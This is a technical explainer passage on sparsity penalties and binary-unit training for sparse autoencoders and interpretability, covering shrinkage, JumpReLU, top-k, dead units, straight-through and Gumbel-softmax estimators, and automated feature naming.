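A penalty that treats 0 and 1 alike does not stop a unit from being on for half of all inputs. To make a unit turn on rarely, training has to favour off over on. It can penalise stronger activations more, hold each unit's average activation near a low target, add a fixed penalty for every active unit, or let only a fixed number of units be active at once. All four methods can keep most units off, but they affect the remaining active units differently, and none makes those units' activations equally strong.

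### Charging for strength

The L1 penalty adds $c$ times the sum of the activations to the training loss. With ReLU units, it is the same as Goroshin and LeCun's saturation penalty. Its slope with respect to a unit's pre-activation is $c$ when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The penalty therefore pushes an active unit down with the same force whether its activation is 0.01 or 10, and stops pushing once the unit is off. A squared penalty, $ca^2$, pushes with force $2ca$, which shrinks as the activation $a$ approaches zero, so it tends to leave many small activations where L1 leaves exact zeros.

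The constant push also affects units that ought to be on. Suppose a unit should report the strength $x$ of some property, and training chooses its activation $a$ to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-a)^2 + c\,a.$$

The derivative is $a - x + c$, so the best activation is $a = x - c$ when $x$ is larger than $c$, and 0 otherwise. The unit stays off for weak cases, and its activation is too low by $c$ in every stronger case. The reconstruction error is at its minimum and almost flat at $a = x$, so lowering the activation slightly barely increases the error but still reduces the penalty. Researchers call this underestimation shrinkage, or feature suppression.

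*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same effect for a common sparse autoencoder loss, which divides the squared error by the number of dimensions $d$ and omits the factor of one half. A feature of true strength $g$ then gets an activation of $g - cd/2$. The reduction doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs, because the feature contributes to the loss only when it is present. With the settings in the post's experiments, $c = 0.002$ and $d = 512$, the formula predicts that every active feature's activation will be about 0.51 below its true strength.

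The post measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on a small language model, Pythia-70m. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions averaged 84–89% of the length of the original activation vectors. The post then froze the encoders, so that the same units would fire on the same inputs, and removed the penalty while retraining the decoders and a scale factor for each unit. This reduced the squared error by about 9% and undid 24% of the damage the SAEs caused to the language model's predictions. Frequent features needed larger corrections than rare ones, which the one-unit derivation doesn't predict. The derivation leaves out the interference between features in a real SAE.

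### Holding the average near a target

An older penalty depends on a unit's average activation over the data, $m_j$, and a chosen target, $t$. It adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$\lambda\sum_j\left[t\ln\frac{t}{m_j}+(1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-m_j}\right].$$

The penalty is zero when every average equals the target, for which Bunescu's lecture slides on autoencoders use 0.05. It needs activations between 0 and 1, such as those of a sigmoid. Its slope with respect to a unit's average activation is

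$$\lambda\,\frac{m_j-t}{m_j(1-m_j)}.$$

With a target of 0.05, the penalty's slope is $1.8\lambda$ at an average activation of 0.5, zero at 0.05 and about $-4\lambda$ at 0.01. Unlike L1, this penalty pushes a unit's activation back up if its average falls below the target. The push on the activation is the same for every input, although a sigmoid again weakens its effect when the activation is near 0 or 1.

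A low average activation doesn't guarantee a low firing rate, because a unit that outputs 0.05 on every input also meets a target average of 0.05. Penalties on the entropy of the average activation have the same weakness.

### Which penalties lower the bias?

Some autoencoders learn sparse codes without an explicit penalty on activity, including contractive autoencoders and denoising autoencoders (which learn to rebuild clean inputs from corrupted ones). In *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) examine the encoder's bias as a possible explanation.

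They assume that the input dimensions are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A unit with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$ then has an average pre-activation of $b$, with variance $\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$, so lowering the average means lowering the bias. They also assume a linear decoder, an activation function with a slope between 0 and 1, and reconstruction errors that are independent across the $n$ input dimensions and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

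Under these assumptions, the slope of the reconstruction error with respect to the bias never exceeds $2\sigma\sqrt{n}\,\|\mathbf{w}\|$ in size. A penalty $R$ with weight $\lambda$ is therefore certain to win if

$$\lambda\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial b} > 2\sigma\sqrt{n}\,\|\mathbf{w}\|,$$

and the next training step then lowers the unit's average pre-activation. A second theorem connects this to sparsity. If the weights stay bounded, then for suitable penalty strengths and over some stretch of training, a lower bound on the share of inputs that leave the unit off never falls.

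Any penalty that increases with a unit's average activation, such as L1 or the Kullback–Leibler penalty with its target set to zero, can push the bias down in this way. The contractive penalty depends on the slope of the activation function, so it lowers the bias only if that slope increases with the pre-activation. ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the bias almost never changes it, so the contractive penalty doesn't push the bias. A sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so the penalty can push a unit towards either end of its range.

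Arpit and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs, using 1,000 hidden units with weights of fixed length. As predicted, a stronger contractive penalty did not change the average firing rate of ReLU units. It made sigmoid units sparser, which the theory allows but doesn't guarantee. Denoising also made ReLU units sparser, although the simplified formula for denoising does not push on the bias. They traced this to a term that averages out over infinitely many corrupted copies of an input but not over the finite number used in training. When they let the weight lengths vary, the trends became unpredictable.

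The theorem gives a sufficient condition for one training step and doesn't determine the final firing rate. The assumption of independent errors is also strong, because an autoencoder that misses a pattern makes related errors in all the dimensions the pattern covers.

### Separating "on or off" from "how strong"

Shrinkage occurs because the L1 penalty grows with activation strength, so the same penalty that turns weak units off also weakens the units that stay on. An L0 penalty instead adds a fixed amount $c$ for each active unit, whatever its strength. In the one-unit example, leaving the unit off gives a reconstruction error of $x^2/2$, while setting its activation to $x$ removes the error but adds a penalty of $c$. The best activation is therefore exactly $x$ when $x$ is above $\sqrt{2c}$ and 0 otherwise.

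The table shows four units whose decoder directions are perpendicular, so each can be treated separately. The price $c$ is 0.5.

| True strength | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| L0 penalty | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Keep the two largest | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

A count of active units changes in whole-number jumps, so it has no useful slope for training to follow. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by computing two numbers for each unit. One is a gate, which switches the unit on if it is positive, and the other sets the unit's strength. They apply the L1 penalty only to the gate. Gradients can't pass through the gate's on/off step, so they add a second reconstruction task that uses the gate's positive values directly. Gated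 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produced reconstructions of about the right length, while ordinary SAEs shrank them more as the penalty increased. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active features for a similar quality of reconstruction.

Better reconstruction did not clearly make the features easier to understand. Raters scored 342 features from the two kinds of SAE as uninterpretable (0), possibly interpretable (1) or interpretable (2), without knowing which kind each came from. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, but a test of whether they were more interpretable was just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.06$).

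When the gate and the strength share the same weights apart from scale, a gated unit is equivalent to a simpler one with the JumpReLU activation function:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases} z & \text{if } z>\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains these units with an L0 penalty and learns a separate threshold $\theta$ for each. The threshold is useful because a unit's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent, and ReLU would pass these small values on. Lowering the bias would remove them but also weaken every genuine response, whereas the threshold removes them without changing strong responses.

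The L0 penalty puts no pressure on the strength of an active unit and affects only the threshold. For a single input, a tiny change in $\theta$ usually changes nothing. Averaged over many inputs, though, the loss changes smoothly, with slope

$$\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\,I \mid z=\theta\,\right]-\lambda\right)p(\theta), \qquad I = 2\theta\,\mathbf{d}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}),$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, $\mathbf{d}$ is the unit's decoder direction and $\lambda$ is the price of an active unit. Raising the threshold switches the unit off for borderline inputs. Each of them then costs $I$ in reconstruction and saves $\lambda$, so the threshold rises when borderline activations aren't worth their price. Training estimates this slope from the few inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around $\theta$.

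On the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs at the same sparsity. Human raters again found the features from both about equally interpretable. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the JumpReLU method to the Qwen3 language models and adds a target for the number of active features.

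### Keeping only the largest activations

A top-k rule needs no penalty at all. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, compute every pre-activation, keep the $k$ largest and set the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big).$$

Training then minimises reconstruction error alone. Only the selected units receive a gradient, and no penalty pushes their activations down. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, kept the same units active on each input and searched for activation strengths that gave better reconstructions. The best strengths were higher on average than the original ones for ReLU SAEs trained with L1, but not for top-k SAEs.

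Under this rule, whether a unit switches on depends on the other units, so a pre-activation of 2 can be enough for one token and not for another. The rule sets how many units are active per token but not how often each one fires.

In their JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that both top-k and JumpReLU SAEs had more features active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and that such features tended to be harder to interpret. These features made up less than 0.06% of each SAE, but in an SAE with 131,000 features, that could be nearly 80 features. Together they could account for about eight of the fewer than 100 features active on an average token.

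A fixed $k$ also gives simple and complicated tokens the same number of active features. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. After training, they replace this rule with a single fixed threshold, so that a token's features no longer depend on the rest of its batch. Some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than ordinary top-k on both models they tested, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but it harmed the language model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest level. They did not test interpretability.

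### Why active units still differ in strength

Without shrinkage, active units keep their original strengths, which can vary. In the table above, the L0 and top-k rules both return 1.5 and 3, so one active unit is twice as strong as the other. JumpReLU removes activations below its threshold but sets no upper limit. L1 shrinkage doesn't equalize the strengths either, because it subtracts the same amount from each.

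Another penalty can make the strengths less equal. The $\ell_1/\ell_2$ ratio divides the sum of the activations on one input by the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|_1}{\|\mathbf{a}\|_2}=\frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}.$$

If $m$ units are active with equal strength, the ratio is $\sqrt{m}$, so its square measures the effective number of active units. Multiplying every activation by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged, so training gains nothing by shrinking the whole code. The slope for one active unit is

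$$\frac{1}{\|\mathbf{a}\|_2}\left(1-a_j\frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|_1}{\|\mathbf{a}\|_2^2}\right).$$

This penalty pushes a unit down if its activation is below $\|\mathbf{a}\|_2^2/\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$ and up if it is above. For activations of 3, 1 and 1, the threshold is $11/5 = 2.2$, so the strongest unit gets stronger and the other two get weaker. For a given number of active units, the ratio is highest when they are equally strong, so the penalty discourages a code in which every active unit is simply "on".

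### Units that never fire

A ReLU unit that is off for every input receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so that loss does not push it to turn back on. The same is true of a unit that is never among the top $k$. These dead units waste capacity. They also make average firing rates misleading, since a layer can look sparser just because more of its units have died.

Large SAEs are especially prone to dead units, which Gao and colleagues define as units that haven't fired in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of units were dead when they took no precautions. To reduce this, they started each unit's encoder weights equal to its decoder direction and added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead units with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error the live units leave. This loss gives those dead units a gradient. In their largest SAE, with 16 million units, only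 7% were dead.

Another remedy is resampling, which periodically gives dead units new starting weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues needed it for gated SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty, but not when the penalty weighted each activation by the length of its decoder direction. JumpReLU SAEs had few dead features without either resampling or an auxiliary loss.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the auxiliary loss to transcoders that share a budget of active features across layers. But the loss doesn't always prevent dead units. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, still finds them in batch top-k SAEs when only 15 units are active on average, and finds even more in a nested variant called Matryoshka. Many of these units do fire occasionally, but so rarely that they are counted as dead. A very low firing rate can therefore be a sign of failed training rather than a precise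 concept.

### Does more sparsity give clearer features?

Whether it is better to have fewer active units depends partly on the test. Gao and colleagues found that simple patterns of tokens explained units better when fewer units were active per token. With more active units, single units better recovered known properties such as sentiment, and removing a unit affected fewer of the language model's predictions. Both advantages reversed when the number of active units approached the number of dimensions in the model.

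Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tested whether a penalty can make units clearer without changing the number active per input. They trained top-k SAEs with 8,192 units on the outputs of three image models, using two photograph collections and $k$ values of 32, 64 and 128. For each of the 18 combinations, they compared an ordinary top-k SAE with two alternatives. One used the $\ell_1/\ell_2$ ratio. The other applied an L1 penalty only to units that were active before the top-k selection but didn't make the cut:

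$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\odot\left(\mathbf{a}^{(i)}-\mathbf{z}^{(i)}\right)\right\|_1.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ holds the activations for image $i$ before selection, $\mathbf{z}^{(i)}$ holds those kept by the selection, and $N$ is the number of images in the batch. The mask $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is 1 for units selected at least once in the batch and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The penalty encourages a unit's activation on an image to be either among the strongest or close to zero.

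The main measure, a monosemanticity score, is the average similarity between the images that activate a unit, giving more weight to images that activate it more strongly. The table gives the mean score for ImageNet photographs with $k = 32$.

| Image model | Top-k alone | With L1 on unselected units | With $\ell_1/\ell_2$ ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
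| Supervised vision transformer | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |

The L1 version raised the mean score in all 18 combinations and changed the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed by at most half a percentage point. When the L1 penalty was applied to the selected units as well, increasing its strength damaged reconstruction much more, and the best monosemanticity score was lower, as we would expect from shrinkage.

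The mask is essential because without it, the penalty also pushes down units that have no reconstruction gradient to counter it. For CLIP on the second photograph collection with $k = 32$, removing the mask raised the number of dead units from 40 to 2,514.

The similarity score comes from the same image model that the SAE decomposes, so a unit could score well by picking out a tight cluster in that model without matching any concept a person would name. Jacquier and colleagues therefore also checked the units against ImageNet's labels. For the supervised model with $k = 32$, the share of a unit's activating images that belonged to its most common class rose from 24% to 38% with the L1 version. This supports the main result, although most activating images still came from other classes. A unit for wheels or fur should respond to many classes, so a low share doesn't prove that a unit is polysemantic.

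Making their ordinary top-k SAEs sparser by lowering $k$ raised the monosemanticity score but worsened reconstruction for every image model and collection.

Results from language models are less consistent. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) tests published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on five collections of labelled text, such as film reviews and news articles. It scores each unit by how much its activation distributions differ between labels, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for fully separate ones. The SAEs scored higher than the model's own neurons on all five collections. On DBpedia, which has 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for neurons, compared with 0.621 and 0.680 for two SAEs.

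Sparser SAEs usually separated the labels better, but there were clear exceptions. On SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, cutting the number of active units from 116 to 55 lowered the score by 18%. On IMDB film reviews, cutting it from 48 to 15 lowered the score by 11.5%. The scores fell even though the measure favours units that rarely fire. It gives a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations fall under one label. With two equally common labels, a unit that fires at random on three texts has a one in four chance of getting that score. The measure can also give a low score to a monosemantic unit, such as one that responds only to Korean text and so doesn't separate positive reviews from negative ones.

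Extra sparsity can also harm a language model's predictions while barely changing reconstruction scores. In their Qwen3 SAEs, He and colleagues found that the share of variance reconstructed was similar whether the target was 80 or 160 active features, but the language model's predictions generally degraded less with 160.

Sparsity penalties can cause absorption, in which the unit for a general feature stays off when a more specific feature is present. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduces this in small artificial examples. Imagine an SAE with one unit for "animal" and another for "dog", whose directions are perpendicular. A picture of a dog should activate both. If the dog unit's direction changes to include the animal direction as well, the SAE can reconstruct the picture with one active unit instead of two. A fixed penalty per active unit then falls by half, and the L1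 penalty for two features of strength 1 falls from $2c$ to about $1.41c$. Reconstruction is just as good, but the animal unit now stays off for dogs, so "animals other than dogs" would describe it more accurately. In the toy examples, absorption can occur even when the two features don't always appear together, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

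## How can a network be trained through units that output only 0 or 1?

A steep sigmoid or a clipped ramp has a nonzero slope for at least some inputs, which training can use. A hard step outputs 1 when the pre-activation $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Like a saturated unit, it therefore passes no training signal to the weights before it. The zero slope is accurate, since a tiny change to those weights almost never changes the output, but training can't use it to find a larger change that would help.

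Making the unit random restores a usable slope. Suppose the unit is on with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and let $L(1)$ and $L(0)$ be the loss with the unit on and off. The average loss, $pL(1)+(1-p)L(0)$, changes smoothly with $z$:

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathbb{E}[L]=p(1-p)\,\big(L(1)-L(0)\big).$$

Computing this slope exactly for a whole layer would mean running the network with every combination of units on and off. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, prove that $(h-p)L$, where $h$ is the sampled output, equals the slope on average. This score-function estimator needs only the final loss. But the loss also depends on every other unit's random choice, so the estimate varies greatly between samples. Bengio and colleagues had to train the part of the network containing the random units at a learning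 rate 100 times smaller than the rest. Most alternatives have less variance but some bias, meaning that their estimates are wrong even on average.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator, which Bengio and colleagues credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, uses the hard step or the random sample in the forward pass. In the backward pass it substitutes a function that has a slope. The substitute can be the identity, with slope 1, or the sigmoid, with slope $p(1-p)$:

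$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,p(1-p).$$

A unit with one input, $x=2$, a weight of 0.4 and a bias of −0.3 has a pre-activation $z$ of 0.5, so a hard step outputs $h=1$. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(h-0.4)^2$, it is 0.18 with the unit on and 0.08 with it off, so the unit should be off. Multiplying the loss's slope at $h=1$, which is 0.6, by the sigmoid's slope at $z=0.5$, which is 0.235, gives an estimated slope of 0.141 for the pre-activation and the bias, and twice that for the weight because $x=2$. With a learning rate of 1, one update lowers the weight to 0.118 and the bias to −0.441. The pre-activation becomes −0.205, which turns the unit off.

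With the unit now off, the slope of the loss is −0.4, because the loss would fall if $h$ could rise to 0.4. The unit can't output 0.4, but the estimator's next update still raises the pre-activation to 0.290, which turns the unit back on. A smaller learning rate makes the jumps smaller, but the pre-activation still hovers around the threshold.

If the unit is random instead, the same error biases the estimate. The table compares the true slope of the average loss with the average of the sigmoid version of the estimate.

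| Probability of being on, $p$ | True slope | Average straight-through estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.024 | 0.052 |
| 0.40 | 0.024 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.021 | −0.021 |

Training lowers $z$ when the slope is positive. The true slope is always positive for this unit, so training with it would move the unit towards off. Training with the estimator instead settles at $p=0.4$, where the unit switches on at random 40% of the time.

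*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) shows that the average estimate replaces the difference between the losses with a first-order approximation, which extends the loss in a straight line from the sampled output. The approximation is exact if the loss is linear in $h$. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) therefore expects low bias when the computation after the unit is nearly linear, and possibly high bias otherwise. Bengio and colleagues write that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer of units, but not necessarily through several layers. The bottom row of the table shows that a curved loss can reverse the sign of the average estimate even for one unit.

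The estimator nevertheless worked well in their experiment on handwritten digits. Each of 2,000 hidden units had a gate that could switch it off, and a penalty pushed each gate towards being on 10% of the time. The network misclassified 1.39% of test images with straight-through gates, 1.89% with the unbiased estimator and 1.60% with ReLU gates. The identity gave better results than the sigmoid's slope. Both substitutes are still in use. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) uses the sigmoid's slope, while *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses the identity but cancels the signal when the pre-activation is above 1 or below −1.

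In *The Concrete Distribution*, Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) objected that nobody had shown that straight-through updates follow the gradient of any loss function. In *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, Ying (2026) finds such a loss for one restricted case, a two-layer classifier that starts from zero and whose output stays saturated. In that case, the identity version of the estimator is exactly gradient descent on a convex loss, which allows guarantees about performance on new data.

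### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison and colleagues independently proposed replacing the random choice during training with a graded version of it. The method covers choices among any number of options. For a single on/off unit it becomes

$$a=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{z+\ell}{\tau}\right),\qquad \ell=\log\frac{u}{1-u},$$

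where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is the temperature. At any temperature, $a$ is above 0.5 with probability $p$, so rounding it reproduces the random binary unit. The backward pass uses the function's real slope, $a(1-a)/\tau$. Here are three draws for a unit with $z=0.5$:

| Draw $u$ | Output, $\tau=1$ | Slope, $\tau=1$ | Output, $\tau=0.1$ | Slope, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
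| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Lowering the temperature brings the outputs closer to 0 and 1, but it also makes the slope nearly zero for most random draws and very large for the few that land near the threshold. Jang and colleagues generally started with a high temperature and lowered it gradually, whereas Maddison and colleagues kept it fixed.

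If the temperature is too high, the network learns to rely on values between 0 and 1 and does worse once hard units replace the graded ones. Maddison and colleagues prove that at temperatures up to 1, the distribution of a binary unit's outputs never peaks between 0 and 1. At higher temperatures, a unit can output a fairly precise intermediate value, which can carry more than one bit.

A straight-through version avoids this gap by rounding $a$ in the forward pass and using the slope of the unrounded value in the backward pass, but this brings back some bias in the gradient. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this version and argues that a biased gradient is acceptable as long as following it lowers the loss.

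### Why only extreme values survive noise

The method of Salakhutdinov and Hinton has a simpler forward rule, $a=\mathrm{sigmoid}(z+n)$, where $n$ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4. The backward pass again uses the real slope. At $z=0$, noise within one standard deviation can move the activation anywhere between 0.018 and 0.982, so the decoder learns little from small pre-activations. At $z=12$, the same range of noise leaves the activation above 0.9996. Large positive pre-activations therefore all give activations near 1, and large negative ones give activations near 0, so the unit can reliably send only one bit.

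Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2011) found in *Discovering Binary Codes for Documents by Learning Deep Generative Models* that, without noise, the code units used precise values between 0 and 1, so rounding them would give poor reconstructions. To keep the noise from disrupting their optimiser, they drew it once for each training document and reused it. A network could in principle adapt to fixed noise, but not when there are far more noise values than parameters.

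The resulting units switched clearly on or off but were hard to interpret. Hinton and Salakhutdinov explain that each unit switches on for a very large set of documents, and that the code is precise only because it combines many such sets.

Weaker noise may not be enough on its own to push units to 0 or 1. Maddison and colleagues point out that noise with a standard deviation of 1 can leave a large peak of activations in the middle of the sigmoid's range. *Discrete Autoencoders for Sequence Models* (Kaiser and Bengio, 2018) uses noise of that size but stretches the sigmoid so that it reaches exactly 0 and 1. It also replaces the sigmoid's output with a hard bit in half of the forward passes, while the backward pass always goes through the graded value. The method worked almost as well without noise, probably because the hard bits already stop the network from relying on middle values.

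Kaiser and Bengio also tried to interpret their codes, in which 16 bits form one symbol. When the encoder could see a wide context, a symbol's meaning depended on the symbols before it. When each symbol encoded exactly eight characters, one symbol consistently produced the word "gallery", but the code used its bits less efficiently.

### Steepening only the backward pass

HashNet and Wu and colleagues' networks steepen the activation function itself. *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung, Ahn and Bengio, 2016) keeps a hard step in the forward pass and steepens only the substitute used in the backward pass, $\max(0,\min(1,(\alpha z+1)/2))$. As $\alpha$ rises from 1 to 5, the slope of the substitute's linear section grows from 0.5 to 2.5, so it matches the step more closely. However, the range of pre-activations that receive a gradient narrows from ±1 to ±0.2, so fewer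 inputs contribute to learning.

Chung and colleagues' network reads text one character at a time, with binary units that decide where a segment ends. On a standard text collection, steepening improved its predictions slightly, from 1.25 to 1.24 bits per character (lower is better). A version with graded units scored 1.27. They dropped steepening on larger text collections because a good schedule was hard to find. In the passages they display, the first layer's unit tended to switch on at spaces or just after them, although nobody had labelled the word boundaries. It also switched on inside some words, for example after "tele" in "telephone".

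### Building the network one unit at a time

Leblanc and Germain (2022), in *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*, avoid the backward pass altogether. Their units output −1 or 1, and their algorithm adds each one as follows:

1. Fit a linear regression that sets most weights to zero, and use its weights as the unit's incoming weights.
2. Try every way of splitting the training examples with a threshold, and keep the one that leaves the least variance in the target values on each side.
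3. Set the outgoing weight and the output bias so that the prediction for each side is its average target.
4. Subtract the predictions from the targets, and fit the next unit to what remains.

Each new unit lowers the training error. The algorithm also retries earlier units, and it can freeze a finished layer and build another on top.

Leblanc and Germain tested it on seven tabular regression datasets with 4 to 20 input columns. It had the lowest test error on three of them and beat a standard straight-through network on six. Its squared error on hourly bike hire was 3,574, against 1,712 for the best competitor, but on a diabetes dataset it reached 3,756 with six hidden units, while no competitor got below 8,800. Leblanc and Germain suspect that nobody had tested the competing methods on this kind of data before, so weak competitors may explain part of the advantage.

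Their case for interpretability rests on one housing dataset. They grew a network until it matched a small decision tree, which took five hidden units and three of the eight inputs. The predicted price, in hundreds of thousands of dollars, starts at 1.00 and rises by:

- 1.27 if the area's median income is above \$65,460;
- 0.60 if it is above \$28,200;
- 0.36 if the area has more than 622 bedrooms;
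- 0.27 if the median house age is above 20 years;
- 1.01 if income in thousands plus 0.59 times the age is above 63.56.

Anyone can check a prediction by adding up these amounts. Leblanc and Germain argue that this makes the model easier to follow than the tree, but they didn't test that on readers. The housing network in their accuracy comparison had 158 hidden units, which would make a much longer list. The inputs also already had names, unlike the activations inside a language model.

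### Comparing the methods

| Method | Bias | Variance | Stability | Gap between training and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | None | High | Needs a low learning rate | None if units stay random |
| Straight-through | Grows with the curvature of the loss | Low | Units can hover at the threshold | None with a hard step |
| Gumbel-softmax | Some, for the binary network | Rises as temperature falls | Depends on temperature | Shrinks as temperature falls |
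| Noise before a sigmoid | Some, for the binary network | Rises with noise | Tolerates a range of noise levels | Small once units saturate |
| Steeper substitute | Intended to fall as slope rises | Rises with slope | Depends on the schedule | None with a hard step |
| Greedy construction | No gradient through the step | No gradient through the step | Training error falls with each unit | None |

In tests by Jang and colleagues, the bias of straight-through mattered much more for modelling whole digits than for completing the bottom half of a digit. They scored the networks with hard units, using a loss where lower is better. On the completion task, straight-through scored 58.9, close to Gumbel-softmax at 58.5 and well ahead of the score function at 72.0. On whole digits, it scored 116.0, worse than the score function at 112.2 and far behind Gumbel-softmax at 105.0.

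Better variance reduction can make unbiased estimators competitive again. In one comparison by Maddison and colleagues, where lower scores are better, an improved score-function method scored 104.4 against the graded relaxation's 107.3 when the connections between layers were linear, but 93.8 against 92.1 when they were nonlinear.

Units that fire at random during training can also behave differently if their probabilities are rounded in use. Bengio and colleagues noticed that a sparsity penalty with a 10% target tended to hold some sigmoid gates near 0.1 on every input. A unit that samples from this probability is binary and on for about 10% of inputs, but its firing carries no information about the input. Rounding the probability at 0.5 would switch the unit off permanently. The researchers did not see this problem with straight-through gates, but they still had to tune the rounding threshold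 to keep 10% of the gates on.

### Why units stop being used

A binary unit has collapsed when it gives the same output for every input. In a layer that selects one option at a time, collapse leaves most options unselected. When Kaiser and Bengio trained a Gumbel-softmax code with 65,536 possible symbols, many runs used only a small portion of them. They added a loss term to spread the choices and tuned it over several runs, but still only 12% of the code's capacity helped a language model predict words, compared with 55% for their noise-based method.

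The backward rule affects whether a collapsed unit can recover. With the sigmoid rule, the slope at a pre-activation of −6 is about 1% of its value at zero, so the unit learns very slowly. If the rule cancels signals beyond ±1, a unit whose pre-activations all lie outside that range receives no signal. The identity rule passes a signal at any pre-activation, even when the unit is off, whereas a ReLU unit that is off receives none. But the signal is proportional to the unit's outgoing weights, and the loss changes those weights only when the unit is on. A unit that is always off and has outgoing weights near zero therefore receives too little signal to recover.

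Noise can occasionally switch on a unit that is usually off, which gives it a chance to learn. For noisy ReLU units, Bengio and colleagues warn that a unit that is usually off gets far fewer chances to learn to turn on than a unit that is usually on gets to learn to turn off. They propose tracking each unit's firing rate and raising its bias whenever the rate falls below a target. This guarantees that the unit fires, but the inputs that switch it on may have nothing in common.

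## How are units named, and how are the names tested?

To find out whether a unit's firings have a common meaning, researchers collect inputs that switch the unit on, name the unit with a short phrase describing what those inputs share, and test whether the name predicts how the unit responds to other inputs. People can do this for a few hundred units. For the hundreds of thousands of features in a large SAE, language models write the names and do most of the testing.

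### From examples to a name

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the procedure. They ran language models on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each SAE feature fired. For each feature, they showed 40 extracts of 32 tokens each to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked it to sum up the pattern briefly. For a feature that fires in phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", the model wrote a description that begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

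Naming a million features this way costs about $200. In tests, Llama's names did about as well as names written by a person. Rare features are harder to name because there are too few examples of them. In SAEs with 131,000 features, an average of 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens.

### Three ways to test a name

A fair test of a name uses inputs that were not used to write it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the oldest test, simulation. GPT-4 wrote a name for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Then, given only a neuron's name and some text, it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Over 1,000 names scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

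Paulo and colleagues replaced the predicted strengths with yes/no judgements:

- In detection, a language model reads the name and a passage, and judges whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether the unit fires on those tokens.

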